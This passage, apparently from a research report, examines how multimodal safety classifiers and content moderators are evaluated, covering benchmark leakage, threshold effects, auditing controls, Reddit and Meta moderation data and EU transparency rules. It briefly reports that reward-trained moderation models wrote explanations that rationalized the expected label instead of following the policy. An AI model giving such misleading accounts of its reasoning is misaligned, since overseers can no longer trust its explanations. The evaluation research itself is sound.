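The Benchmark Card measures what a model can do without the picture's content, but it has no field for what a model can do with the picture alone. This leaves a gap for VSCBench (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which consists of 3,600 image-text pairs that look or read alike but differ in safety. Barrios and Barrios found that neither the file data nor the requests gave away the labels in the part of VSCBench they tested. However, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal representations of the pictures alone, and these reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen pictures from both VSCBench and MSSBench.

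Many of the unsafe pictures must therefore look dangerous whatever the user asks. Each picture in MSSBench's chat part appears with several requests but always has the same label. A good score on these sets can show that a classifier recognizes dangerous scenes, but not that it considers what the user wants to do in them.

VLGuard has a cruder cue, which is colour. Zhang and colleagues report that colour statistics alone separate its labels with an AUROC of 0.989. This figure probably describes how well colour separates safe from unsafe pictures. It can't refer to the labels of whole items, each a picture with a request, because more than half of the pictures appear with both a safe and an unsafe request, and they calculate that looking up each picture's labels would give only 0.721. A guard can label VLGuard by judging the picture and the request separately, so a colour rule could largely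 replace its judgement of the picture.

### Visual leakage and VLSBench

Two years before these audits, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, described a related problem as visual safety information leakage. A request leaks when it repeats the danger in the picture, as when a photograph of gambling comes with a question about an online gambling site. Formally, an unsafe item with text T and image I leaks if a safety judge J gives the same label without the image:

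J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe.

They used a version of Llama Guard 3 that accepts images as the judge on four test sets.

| Items flagged | With the picture | Also from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| JailbreakV | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% |

When the pictures were removed, the judge still flagged nearly every item it had flagged with them. But a judge that ignores pictures would produce the same result, and this one may come close to ignoring them. Wang and colleagues, who trained SafeAtlas Guard, measured an F1 score of zero for this judge on two sets of pictures. The judge may also have missed items whose harm depends on the picture, since it flagged only 31% of the HarmBench items.

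A training experiment gives better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA to answer safely, using either text alone or text with pictures.

| Safe answers | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Trained on text | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| Trained on text and pictures | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |

Training on text alone was enough on the two older sets. On VLSBench, which Hu and colleagues built to avoid leakage, training with pictures worked better, though neither method worked well. To make its 2,241 items, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests until the wording no longer revealed the danger, then discarded items that were still harmful as text or had become safe. The scores on all three sets measure chatbots' answers rather than safety labels.

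Every item in VLSBench is unsafe, as Wang and colleagues point out, so an auditor who uses it to test classifiers needs to add safe items with similar pictures and requests.

### Ranking a pair correctly but labelling it wrongly

Even on a sound test set, accuracy doesn't show why a model fails. It may fail to see that one scene is riskier than another, or it may see this and still put both on the same side of its threshold. Barrios and Barrios separate these cases by comparing a model's accuracy, A, with its ranking rate, R, which is the share of pairs in which the unsafe item gets the higher score. Random scores give 50% for both. The gap has three parts:

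R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC),

where A* is the accuracy at the best single threshold for the whole set. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.5.

| Situation | Score, safe picture | Score, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Railway | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Swimming pool | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Campfire | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The unsafe picture scores higher in every pair, so R is 100%. The model labels only the unsafe campfire "unsafe", so five of the eight labels are right and A is 62.5%. A threshold of 0.18 would get seven right, so A* is 87.5%. If every safe picture is matched with every unsafe one, the unsafe picture scores higher in 15 of the 16 matches, so the AUROC is 93.75%.

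The threshold part is 25 points, which a better threshold would recover. The overlap part is 6.25 points, lost because the safe campfire scores higher than the unsafe ladder, so no single threshold can classify both correctly. The within-pair part is also 6.25 points, because the campfire and the ladder are different situations, and ranking them in the wrong order lowers the AUROC but not R.

These are the results for the two open models that ranked MSSBench's chat items best.

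| Percent or percentage points | R | A | Threshold part | Overlap part | Within-pair part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 88.0 | 69.8 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 89.5 | 72.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Among pairs that a model ranked correctly but labelled wrongly, Qwen3.5-2B nearly always labelled both scenes safe (280 of 288 pairs), while LFM2.5-VL-3B usually labelled both unsafe (211 of 250).

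Part of the gap is no failure at all, because choosing the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one. If safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width, the expected gap at the best threshold is

AUROC − Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen3.5-2B this is 8.2 of the 18.2 points. On MSSBench chat, ten of the fourteen models had a gap clearly larger than expected.

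The threshold part also depends on how the instructions are worded, ranging from 1.5 to 10.3 points for Qwen3.5-2B. These estimates are slightly too large because A* uses the same labels it is scored on. When Barrios and Barrios chose the threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half, it recovered 8.3 points for Qwen3.5-2B and 5.4 for LFM2.5-VL-3B.

Recovering the within-pair part requires comparing scenes from the same situation. VSCBench has three safe and three unsafe pictures for each request, so Barrios and Barrios could use the average score of the six as the threshold. Balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items) was 6.8 points higher than when they grouped pictures from different requests. A platform judging a single post will rarely have other pictures from the same situation to compare it with.

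### Why thresholds from balanced batches fail

An operator without labels can set the threshold at the average score of a batch. On MSSBench chat, which is half unsafe, this recovered 77% of the threshold part for Qwen3.5-2B and 99% for LFM2.5-VL-3B. But the average depends on the share of unsafe items. If safe items score −1 on average and unsafe items +1, the batch average is 0 when half the items are unsafe and −0.8 when 10% are.

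| Unsafe share of batch | Threshold | Unsafe items flagged | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | −0.80 | 96% | 42% |
| 1% | −0.98 | 98% | 49% |
| 100% | +1 | 50% | – |

When few items are unsafe, the average lies in the middle of the safe scores, and the rule flags nearly half of the safe items. If 1% of items were unsafe, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. In a batch of only unsafe items, the rule makes the opposite error and misses many of them. Barrios and Barrios found that an average of the two models' scores flagged only 52.5% of the items in all-unsafe batches from MSSBench chat.

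Keeping the threshold at 0 would hold both error rates steady as prevalence changes, but at 1% prevalence only about 5% of flags would be correct. Barrios and Barrios also used labelled examples to set a threshold at which the two-model average missed about 10% of unsafe items at any prevalence. At that threshold, the average passed only 20 to 65% of safe items, depending on the test set.

### Controls for an auditor

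An auditor can find most of these problems by running the classifier again on parts of each item.

| Control | Input | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The request without a picture | The wording gives the label away |
| Blank image | The request with a plain grey picture | The same, with an image still present |
| Image only | The picture with a neutral request | The picture is enough by itself |
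| File data only | Size, format and compression, given to a simple rule | The files give the label away |
| Shared request | One request with a safe and an unsafe picture | The classifier responds to the picture |
| Shared picture | One picture with a safe and an unsafe request | The classifier responds to the request |

The text-only and blank-image controls are both needed because removing a picture can change a model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. On 200 VLSBench items, Qwen2-VL answered safely 16% of the time with the picture and 29.5% without it. Its refusals rose from 1% to 19.5%, perhaps because the questions referred to a missing picture. If a set passes the text-only control, models should do worse on it without the pictures. This happened in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, where performance fell most on unsafe items.

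A high score on the first four controls shows that a shortcut exists, but the classifier may not use it. The auditor can check by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the items that the shortcut mislabels, as Barrios and Barrios did with image size. The auditor should report accuracy separately for safe and unsafe items. Of the 212 items that the size rule got wrong, 170 were unsafe, so a classifier that flags too much would have high overall accuracy on them.

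When paired test items share one component, the other component alone can still determine the label. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, and a simple classifier given only a grey picture and the request reached an AUROC of 0.96. They therefore built groups of four items by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture or only the request can rank that item first in at most half of the groups. Classifiers trained on combined representations from two models did so in 96% and 93% of groups.

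AUROC over all items is a weaker measure here because a rule that flags every hazardous scene scores 0.83. The rule ranks the unsafe item above two of the three safe items and ties it with the third.

Even the groups of four don't require a joint judgement, because adding a risk score for the picture to one for the request would rank the unsafe item first. Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers given separate representations of the picture and the request did almost as well, at 93% and 86%.

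A stricter design would make each request unsafe with a different picture. For example, the pictures could show a paddling pool and a deep pool, and the requests could be "Can I dive in?" and "Can my toddler sit in this?" Diving is dangerous only in the paddling pool, and sitting is dangerous for the toddler only in the deep one. No sum of a picture score and a request score can rank both dangerous combinations above both safe ones.

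## How do classifiers compare with human moderators?

A classifier that makes many mistakes may still be an improvement if the human moderators it replaces make more. Meta is already replacing moderators with AI, which did half of the company's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta hopes to pass 90% for some content formats by the end of the year. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the labels have improved, because platforms publish little about how accurate their moderators were.

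### How moderators work

Large platforms outsource much of their moderation. Accenture is one of the companies that supply Meta with moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Items usually enter a moderator's queue because a classifier flagged them or a user reported them. According to Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), moderators typically judge hundreds of items a day, spending only seconds on each. They have to memorize complex policies that change frequently, so an auditor who compares today's classifier with last year's human decisions may be comparing judgments made under different rules.

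According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a classifier that reads written policies, platforms also largely forbid frontline moderators from using their own judgement, and write frontline policies as black-and-white codes. Escalation teams can consider the purpose of a rule, but they see only a tiny fraction of decisions.

Platforms have several ways to check the work, and each one misses something.

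| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Double review | Two moderators judge the same item separately | Mistakes that both make |
| Seeded test items | The queue includes items with known labels | Mistakes on content unlike the test items |
| Escalation | A moderator passes a doubtful item to a specialist | Mistakes the moderator feels sure about |
| Appeal | A user asks for a second decision | Wrong decisions that nobody contests |

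Double review can provide an estimate of accuracy without any reference labels. If two moderators are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a share D = 2a(1 − a) of items. Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

A disagreement rate of 10% then implies that each moderator is right about 95% of the time. This estimate is too high if the moderators' mistakes are correlated, for instance because both learned the same misreading in training.

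Seeded items measure accuracy directly, but only roughly. A moderator who gets 45 of 50 right could have a true accuracy from 79% to 96%. Seeded items also tend to be clear-cut, since somebody had to be confident of the answer before putting them in the queue, so scores on them probably overstate moderators' accuracy.

### What research annotators don't see

Annotators in research studies usually see a text or picture by itself, while a moderator may also see who posted it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives an example of moderation model input that includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. "New stock in, message me" is harmless from a bookshop but suspicious from an account whose last ten posts show pills. If an annotator who saw only the message disagreed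 with a moderator who also saw the account, neither would necessarily be wrong.

Careful labelling is also much slower than ordinary moderation. At Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred examples, and training expert reviewers to match those labels takes a couple of months. The experts then produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need further rounds of correction. Blackwell's typical moderator judges hundreds of items a day. An audit that uses expert labels as its reference therefore holds a classifier to a standard that frontline moderators don't have time to meet.

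Some research annotators work nearly as fast as moderators. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 American adults which of two invented posts was more likely to break a policy. The median answer took 11.2 seconds. People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one, and three AI models also wrote longer reasoning for those pairs. Davidson suggests that platforms could send cases to people when a model's reasoning is long. That signal looks weak, since a one standard deviation increase in reasoning length corresponded to only about one extra second of human time. Meta helped fund the study, which measured effort and not accuracy.

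Figures for professional moderators' accuracy are scarce. Meta's enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook doesn't separate human decisions from automated ones, and it leaves out missed violations. A figure from Bluesky, where annotators found 83.7% of a sample of moderated posts unsafe, has the same two limits. The most detailed public record of moderators' decisions comes from Reddit, where most moderators are volunteers.

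### Reddit's disputed cases

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, collected five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. The logs contain 4.3 million actions by 783 people and 67 bots. Each action approved or removed a post or comment. A case is one post or comment and all the actions on it. It counts as disputed if more than one moderator acted on it and they didn't all take the same action.

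Disputed cases contain 578,251 actions, or 13.5% of the total. Each disputed case has at least two actions, so there are at most about 289,000 such cases, or 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs. The paper also describes the 13.5% as one in seven cases, which can't be right.

Two of the paper's figures about bots also conflict. One is that 46% of disputed cases involved a bot. The other is that 87% began with a bot and ended with a person, so at least 87% must have involved a bot. The counts behind the 46% add up to 578,251, the number of actions, so it can't be a share of cases. It is probably the share of actions that bots took. If every disputed case had exactly two actions, the sequences in the paper would imply a share of 48%, and a few extra human actions would lower that to 46%. If so, bots were involved in about nine out of ten disputed cases, not the "almost half" reported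 in the abstract.

Alipour and colleagues found that in 93% of the cases that began with a bot and ended with a person, the bot removed a comment and a person then approved it. They call this over-moderation by bots. Most of the bots seem to have followed simple rules, though, so the result is weak evidence about learned classifiers. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". Some removals may not have been judgments about the content, since at least one community held back every comment by default until a moderator had looked at it. Bots took about 1.9 million actions, and at most about 250,000 cases went from a bot to a person, so people overruled no more than about 13% of the bots' actions. However, they may never have looked at most of the rest.

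When two human moderators disagreed, the one who decided later had on average 51 more days of experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. But 51 days is a small difference, given that some of these moderators had joined as early as 2012, and senior moderators may have the authority to overrule others without having better judgement.

### Language models on 24,000 Reddit cases

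The researchers then took 1,000 cases from each community, half of them disputed. Each half had 250 cases where the last action was a removal and 250 where it was an approval. The researchers gave six language models each comment, along with the community's name, description and rules, and asked them whether to approve or remove it. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the models, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions.

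| Macro-F1 | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50 on an even mix of approvals and removals, so the models did badly even on cases that no moderator had disputed.

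Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder, but the table supports this only for disputes between people. Disputed cases involving a bot were nearly as easy as undisputed cases handled only by people, while undisputed cases involving a bot were as hard as disputes between people. Part of the pattern may come from how the cases were divided. The disputed half is balanced as a whole, but each of its two columns may not be, and bots' disputes usually end in approval. If 90% of the cases in a column had the same outcome, a coin toss would score only 0.40.

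The reference label is another problem because the study treats the last action as the truth. When two people disagree, whoever acted last is right by definition. One comment that ended in removal reads "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment." Those words alone don't show why a moderator removed it. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and if such comments are in the test, their labels may have nothing to do with their content. Moderators could see the thread, but the models weren't given it. No moderators took the test with the same limited information, so the models' low scores don't show that a person would have done better.

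The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and most are political or controversial. Alipour and colleagues left out everything after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it could not have influenced the moderators' decisions. The models they tested are no longer among the strongest.

### Can two opposite decisions both be correct?

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue that agreement with moderators' past decisions is a poor measure of a classifier's error, because classifiers are constantly marked wrong for decisions the rules allow. For example, under the rule "be civil", one moderator might remove the comment "that's a dumb take" and another might leave it up, and the rule arguably allows either. If the reference label came from the first moderator, a classifier that approved the comment would be marked wrong. O'Herlihy and Català work at Reddit,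 which has an interest in how much moderation it can automate.

They propose asking whether the written rules support a decision. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It receives the content, the rules, earlier decisions from the community and the proposed decision. It has to cite a rule before it grades the decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. It also states whether the opposite decision could be justified. Two indices summarize the results:

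defensibility index = decisions graded robustly or plausibly defensible / all decisions

ambiguity index = decisions whose opposite could also be justified / all decisions.

O'Herlihy and Català had a model make moderation decisions on past Reddit content, then scored those decisions both ways. None of the decisions took effect on the site.

| | Random sample (26,902) | Sample with more contested cases (19,899) |
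|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Share of "missed" removals that the judge found defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The paper attributes the gap between the first two rows, 33 to 47 percentage points, to measuring agreement. But F1 doesn't count correct approvals, whereas the defensibility index does. In the contested sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. Using that agreement rate instead of F1 reduces the gap from 33 points to 21.

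Ambiguity also doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreements. The judge accepted the model's decision in 5,449 of the 6,760 disagreements, but it marked only about 4,950 decisions in the whole sample as ambiguous. Many of those must be decisions the judge rejected, because when one decision is indefensible, the opposite one is usually defensible. In the random sample, the judge marked 86 to 90% of rejected decisions as ambiguous. If the rate was the same in the whole sample, only about 2,700 of the decisions marked ambiguous were ones the judge accepted. So in at least about half of the 5,449 cases, the judge found that the rules supported the model's decision and not the moderator's.

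Those moderators may have made mistakes, or they may have enforced a norm that their community never wrote down. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a written policy in a prompt can't fully govern how a model moderates. If a model approves a post that the written rules allow, its decision is correct in an audit against those rules, but members of the community may still see it as an error.

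### Who checks the judge?

All of these results depend on a language model's judgments of what the rules allow, and people checked those judgments on only 30 cases. The 121 raters broadly agreed with the model (a rank correlation of 0.66), but with so few cases the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

The judge also seems lenient. In the contested sample, it accepted 81% of the model's decisions that the moderator had disagreed with, and about 91% of those the moderator had agreed with. Approvals are particularly easy to defend because it is enough that no rule prohibits the content. An auditor could test for this leniency by scoring a model that approves everything. If that model's defensibility index were close to 92%, the figure in the table would be very weak evidence of good moderation.

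O'Herlihy and Català tested the judge on deliberately bad decisions, with mixed results. Its scores, combined with a check that the cited rule exists, caught 115 of the 123 decisions they had reversed, but were worse at catching invented justifications. They report in one place that 30% of these escaped, but elsewhere they list 39 of 77, or 51%. All 39 were approvals of content that moderators had removed, and all cited real rules. The claim that 80% of the model's misses are defensible concerns the same kind of decision, where the judge is least dependable.

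The judge's grades can also change from one run to the next. One test ran the judge 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of which were chosen because they were unstable. In 44 of the 100 cases, the judge rated the same decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of runs.

The best evidence for the indices comes from an experiment with the rules of AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community. The judge graded the same 37,286 decisions three times, each time with a different level of detail in the rules.

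| Rules given to the judge | Defensibility index | Ambiguity index |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Headings with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Most of the apparent ambiguity disappeared once the rules had short descriptions. An operator could use this method to find rules that need rewriting, even without trusting the judge's individual grades. The experiment shows that the judge responds to the rules, but it doesn't establish that the judge applies them correctly.

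O'Herlihy and Català would automate decisions only in communities with a defensibility index of at least 90% and an ambiguity index of at most 15%, which would cover 79% of decisions. They report that the share of indefensible decisions would be 2.72% instead of 5.66%. They call this a 64.9% reduction, but the reduction calculated from those two figures is 52%.

The agreement trap exists whether or not one trusts the judge. Evaluators could avoid it by adding a third reference label, "either decision is valid", for human experts to assign.

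### Meta's comparisons with its own moderators

Liu and colleagues describe how Meta uses reinforcement learning to train language models for three moderation tasks from its platforms. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. A few hundred examples often worked as well as tens of thousands did with conventional training, which matters when experts produce only a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues call the resulting models "capable of surpassing average human performance and approaching expert-level accuracy", but they give no human score for any of the three tasks.

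The models' scores vary too much to fill that gap. On the first task, an 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.61 in one experiment and 0.87 in another. On the third task, asking the model to reconsider before finalizing its label raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. A moderator has one rate of catching violations and one rate of false alarms, with no threshold to adjust. To compare a model with moderators, Meta would have to measure both rates for the moderators and set the model's threshold to match one of them.

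The paper's results also suggest that a model's explanations can be misleading. When the reward depended only on the final label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that had first learned from worked examples kept writing full explanations, but these increasingly rationalized the expected label instead of following from the policy. It helped to reward the quality of the reasoning as well.

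Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It reports that Meta's new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. These claims are impressive, but they are all relative to human performance. Catching twice as much could mean catching 20% of violations instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 45%. If people reviewed only reported posts while the AI scanned everything, the AI could also find twice as many violations without judging any single post better.

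Meta adds that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and that it deploys the system only if it consistently outperforms current methods. If the experienced reviewers' decisions serve as the correct answers, this comparison measures agreement and has the same weakness that O'Herlihy and Català describe.

By November the advantage looked much smaller. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta told the *Guardian* its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The March figures described selected policy areas, which may explain the difference. Suppose moderators removed 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. On Meta's November figures, the AI would wrongly remove about 78 and correctly remove about 1,001 instead of 910, so precision would rise from 91% to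 93%.

Meta employees told the newspaper that the systems misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts could be true, because results could be much worse in some languages even with an average improvement of 13%. The employees were anonymous and gave no error rates, and Meta's statement included none by language.

### What the EU requires platforms to report

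The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission's summary, these reports include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Very large platforms must also break down the accuracy figures by official EU language, which would help to test the complaint about languages other than English.

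Companies used to choose their own format for transparency reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates with sections on automated tools, complaints and moderation staff. Data collection under the templates began on July 1, 2025, and the first reports were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Most platforms report once a year and very large ones twice. The reports include the share of decisions that are fully or partly automated and the number that platforms reversed after complaints, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

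The common format alone doesn't make the error rates comparable, because the Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that it should mean precision and recall. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its classifier removes 8,000 posts, 7,200 of them correctly, and the platform restores 200 after users appeal. The platform could report an error rate of 10% (the share of removals that were wrong), 28% (the share of rule-breaking posts the classifier missed) or 2.5% (the share of removals reversed on appeal).

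| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all posts | 3,600 of 1,000,000 | 0.36% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 200 of 8,000 | 2.5% |
| Wrong removals among all removals | 800 of 8,000 | 10% |
| Violations missed | 2,800 of 10,000 | 28% |

A reader needs to know which one a report uses, who supplied the correct labels and how the company chose the items.

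Platforms have to report accuracy only for their automated systems. They have to describe their human moderators and say how many they employ, but they don't have to publish how often those moderators are wrong. Even perfect reports would therefore lack the human error rates needed to compare classifiers with people. Comparing platforms is also hard, because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms.

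### Why reversals on appeal don't give an error rate

The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. It is tempting to conclude that 30% of decisions are wrong, but people choose whether to appeal. If e is the share of removals that are wrong, w the share of wrong removals that users appeal and r the share of correct removals that they appeal, then, with a perfect review of every appeal,

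reversal rate = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r).

This equals e only if w = r, that is, if users whose posts deserved removal appeal as often as users whose posts didn't. Two invented platforms show how far apart the rates can be.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong removals | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 700 | 700 |
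| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but most of its users don't appeal, perhaps because the form is hard to find. If appealing were easier, its reversal rate could rise even if its moderation stayed the same.

Appeal reviews are imperfect too. The same company decides the appeal under the same policy, so it may repeat its mistake. It may also reverse a decision that was correct on the evidence available at the time, because the user has since explained the context. Users have no reason to appeal when a platform wrongly leaves their posts up, so reversals provide very little information about missed violations.

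Independent out-of-court dispute bodies reverse platforms' decisions even more often. Eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed a little over 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. Users who take a dispute that far probably have unusually strong cases, so this figure is a worse estimate of the error rate than the 30%.

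Platforms reversed about 50 million decisions, which is a rough minimum for the number that were wrong. Auditors can also use a sudden rise in reversals for one language or rule to decide where to take a random sample, which has to include decisions that nobody appealed.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether a classifier is better than moderators, an auditor should have both judge the same items, drawn from everything the platform has to moderate and not only from a queue that a classifier filled. Gemma 4 scored much higher on moderated Bluesky posts than on random ones, so comparing a moderator's score on queued posts with a classifier's score on random posts would be meaningless.

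The classifier and the moderators should also see the same context, including the thread, the account's history and any local rules. Repeating the test with only the post would show how much the context helps each. Moderators should work at their normal pace, because a test that gives them ten minutes per post is a poor guide to how they perform when they have only seconds.

Classifiers and moderators also need the same version of the policy, including any internal guidance that moderators rely on. When Berlin and Swanda had people and models apply the same specification, one clause that most of the people overlooked may have caused much of the difference between the two groups.

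The reference labels should come from experts who don't know whether the classifier or the moderator made each decision. Moderators' past decisions shouldn't be used as reference labels, because that would make the moderators right by definition. The experts should check items where the classifier and moderator agreed as well as those where they disagreed. They should also be able to rule that an item could validly be decided either way.

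Here is an invented result for 200 posts that the experts judged unsafe. The auditor used other data to set the classifier's threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of safe posts as the moderators do.

| Unsafe posts | Moderator flags | Moderator misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 145 | 25 | 170 |
| Classifier misses | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The classifier's recall is 85% and the moderator's is 80%. Because both judged the same posts, only the 40 posts on which they differed affect the comparison, and the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The test therefore doesn't show which is better. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 620 unsafe posts. Many moderators should judge them, since one person's results may not be typical.

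The table also shows that the classifier and the moderators miss different posts. Flagging every post that either one flags would raise recall to 92.5% but also cause more false alarms. A platform deciding how many moderators to keep should therefore test the combination as well as each alone.
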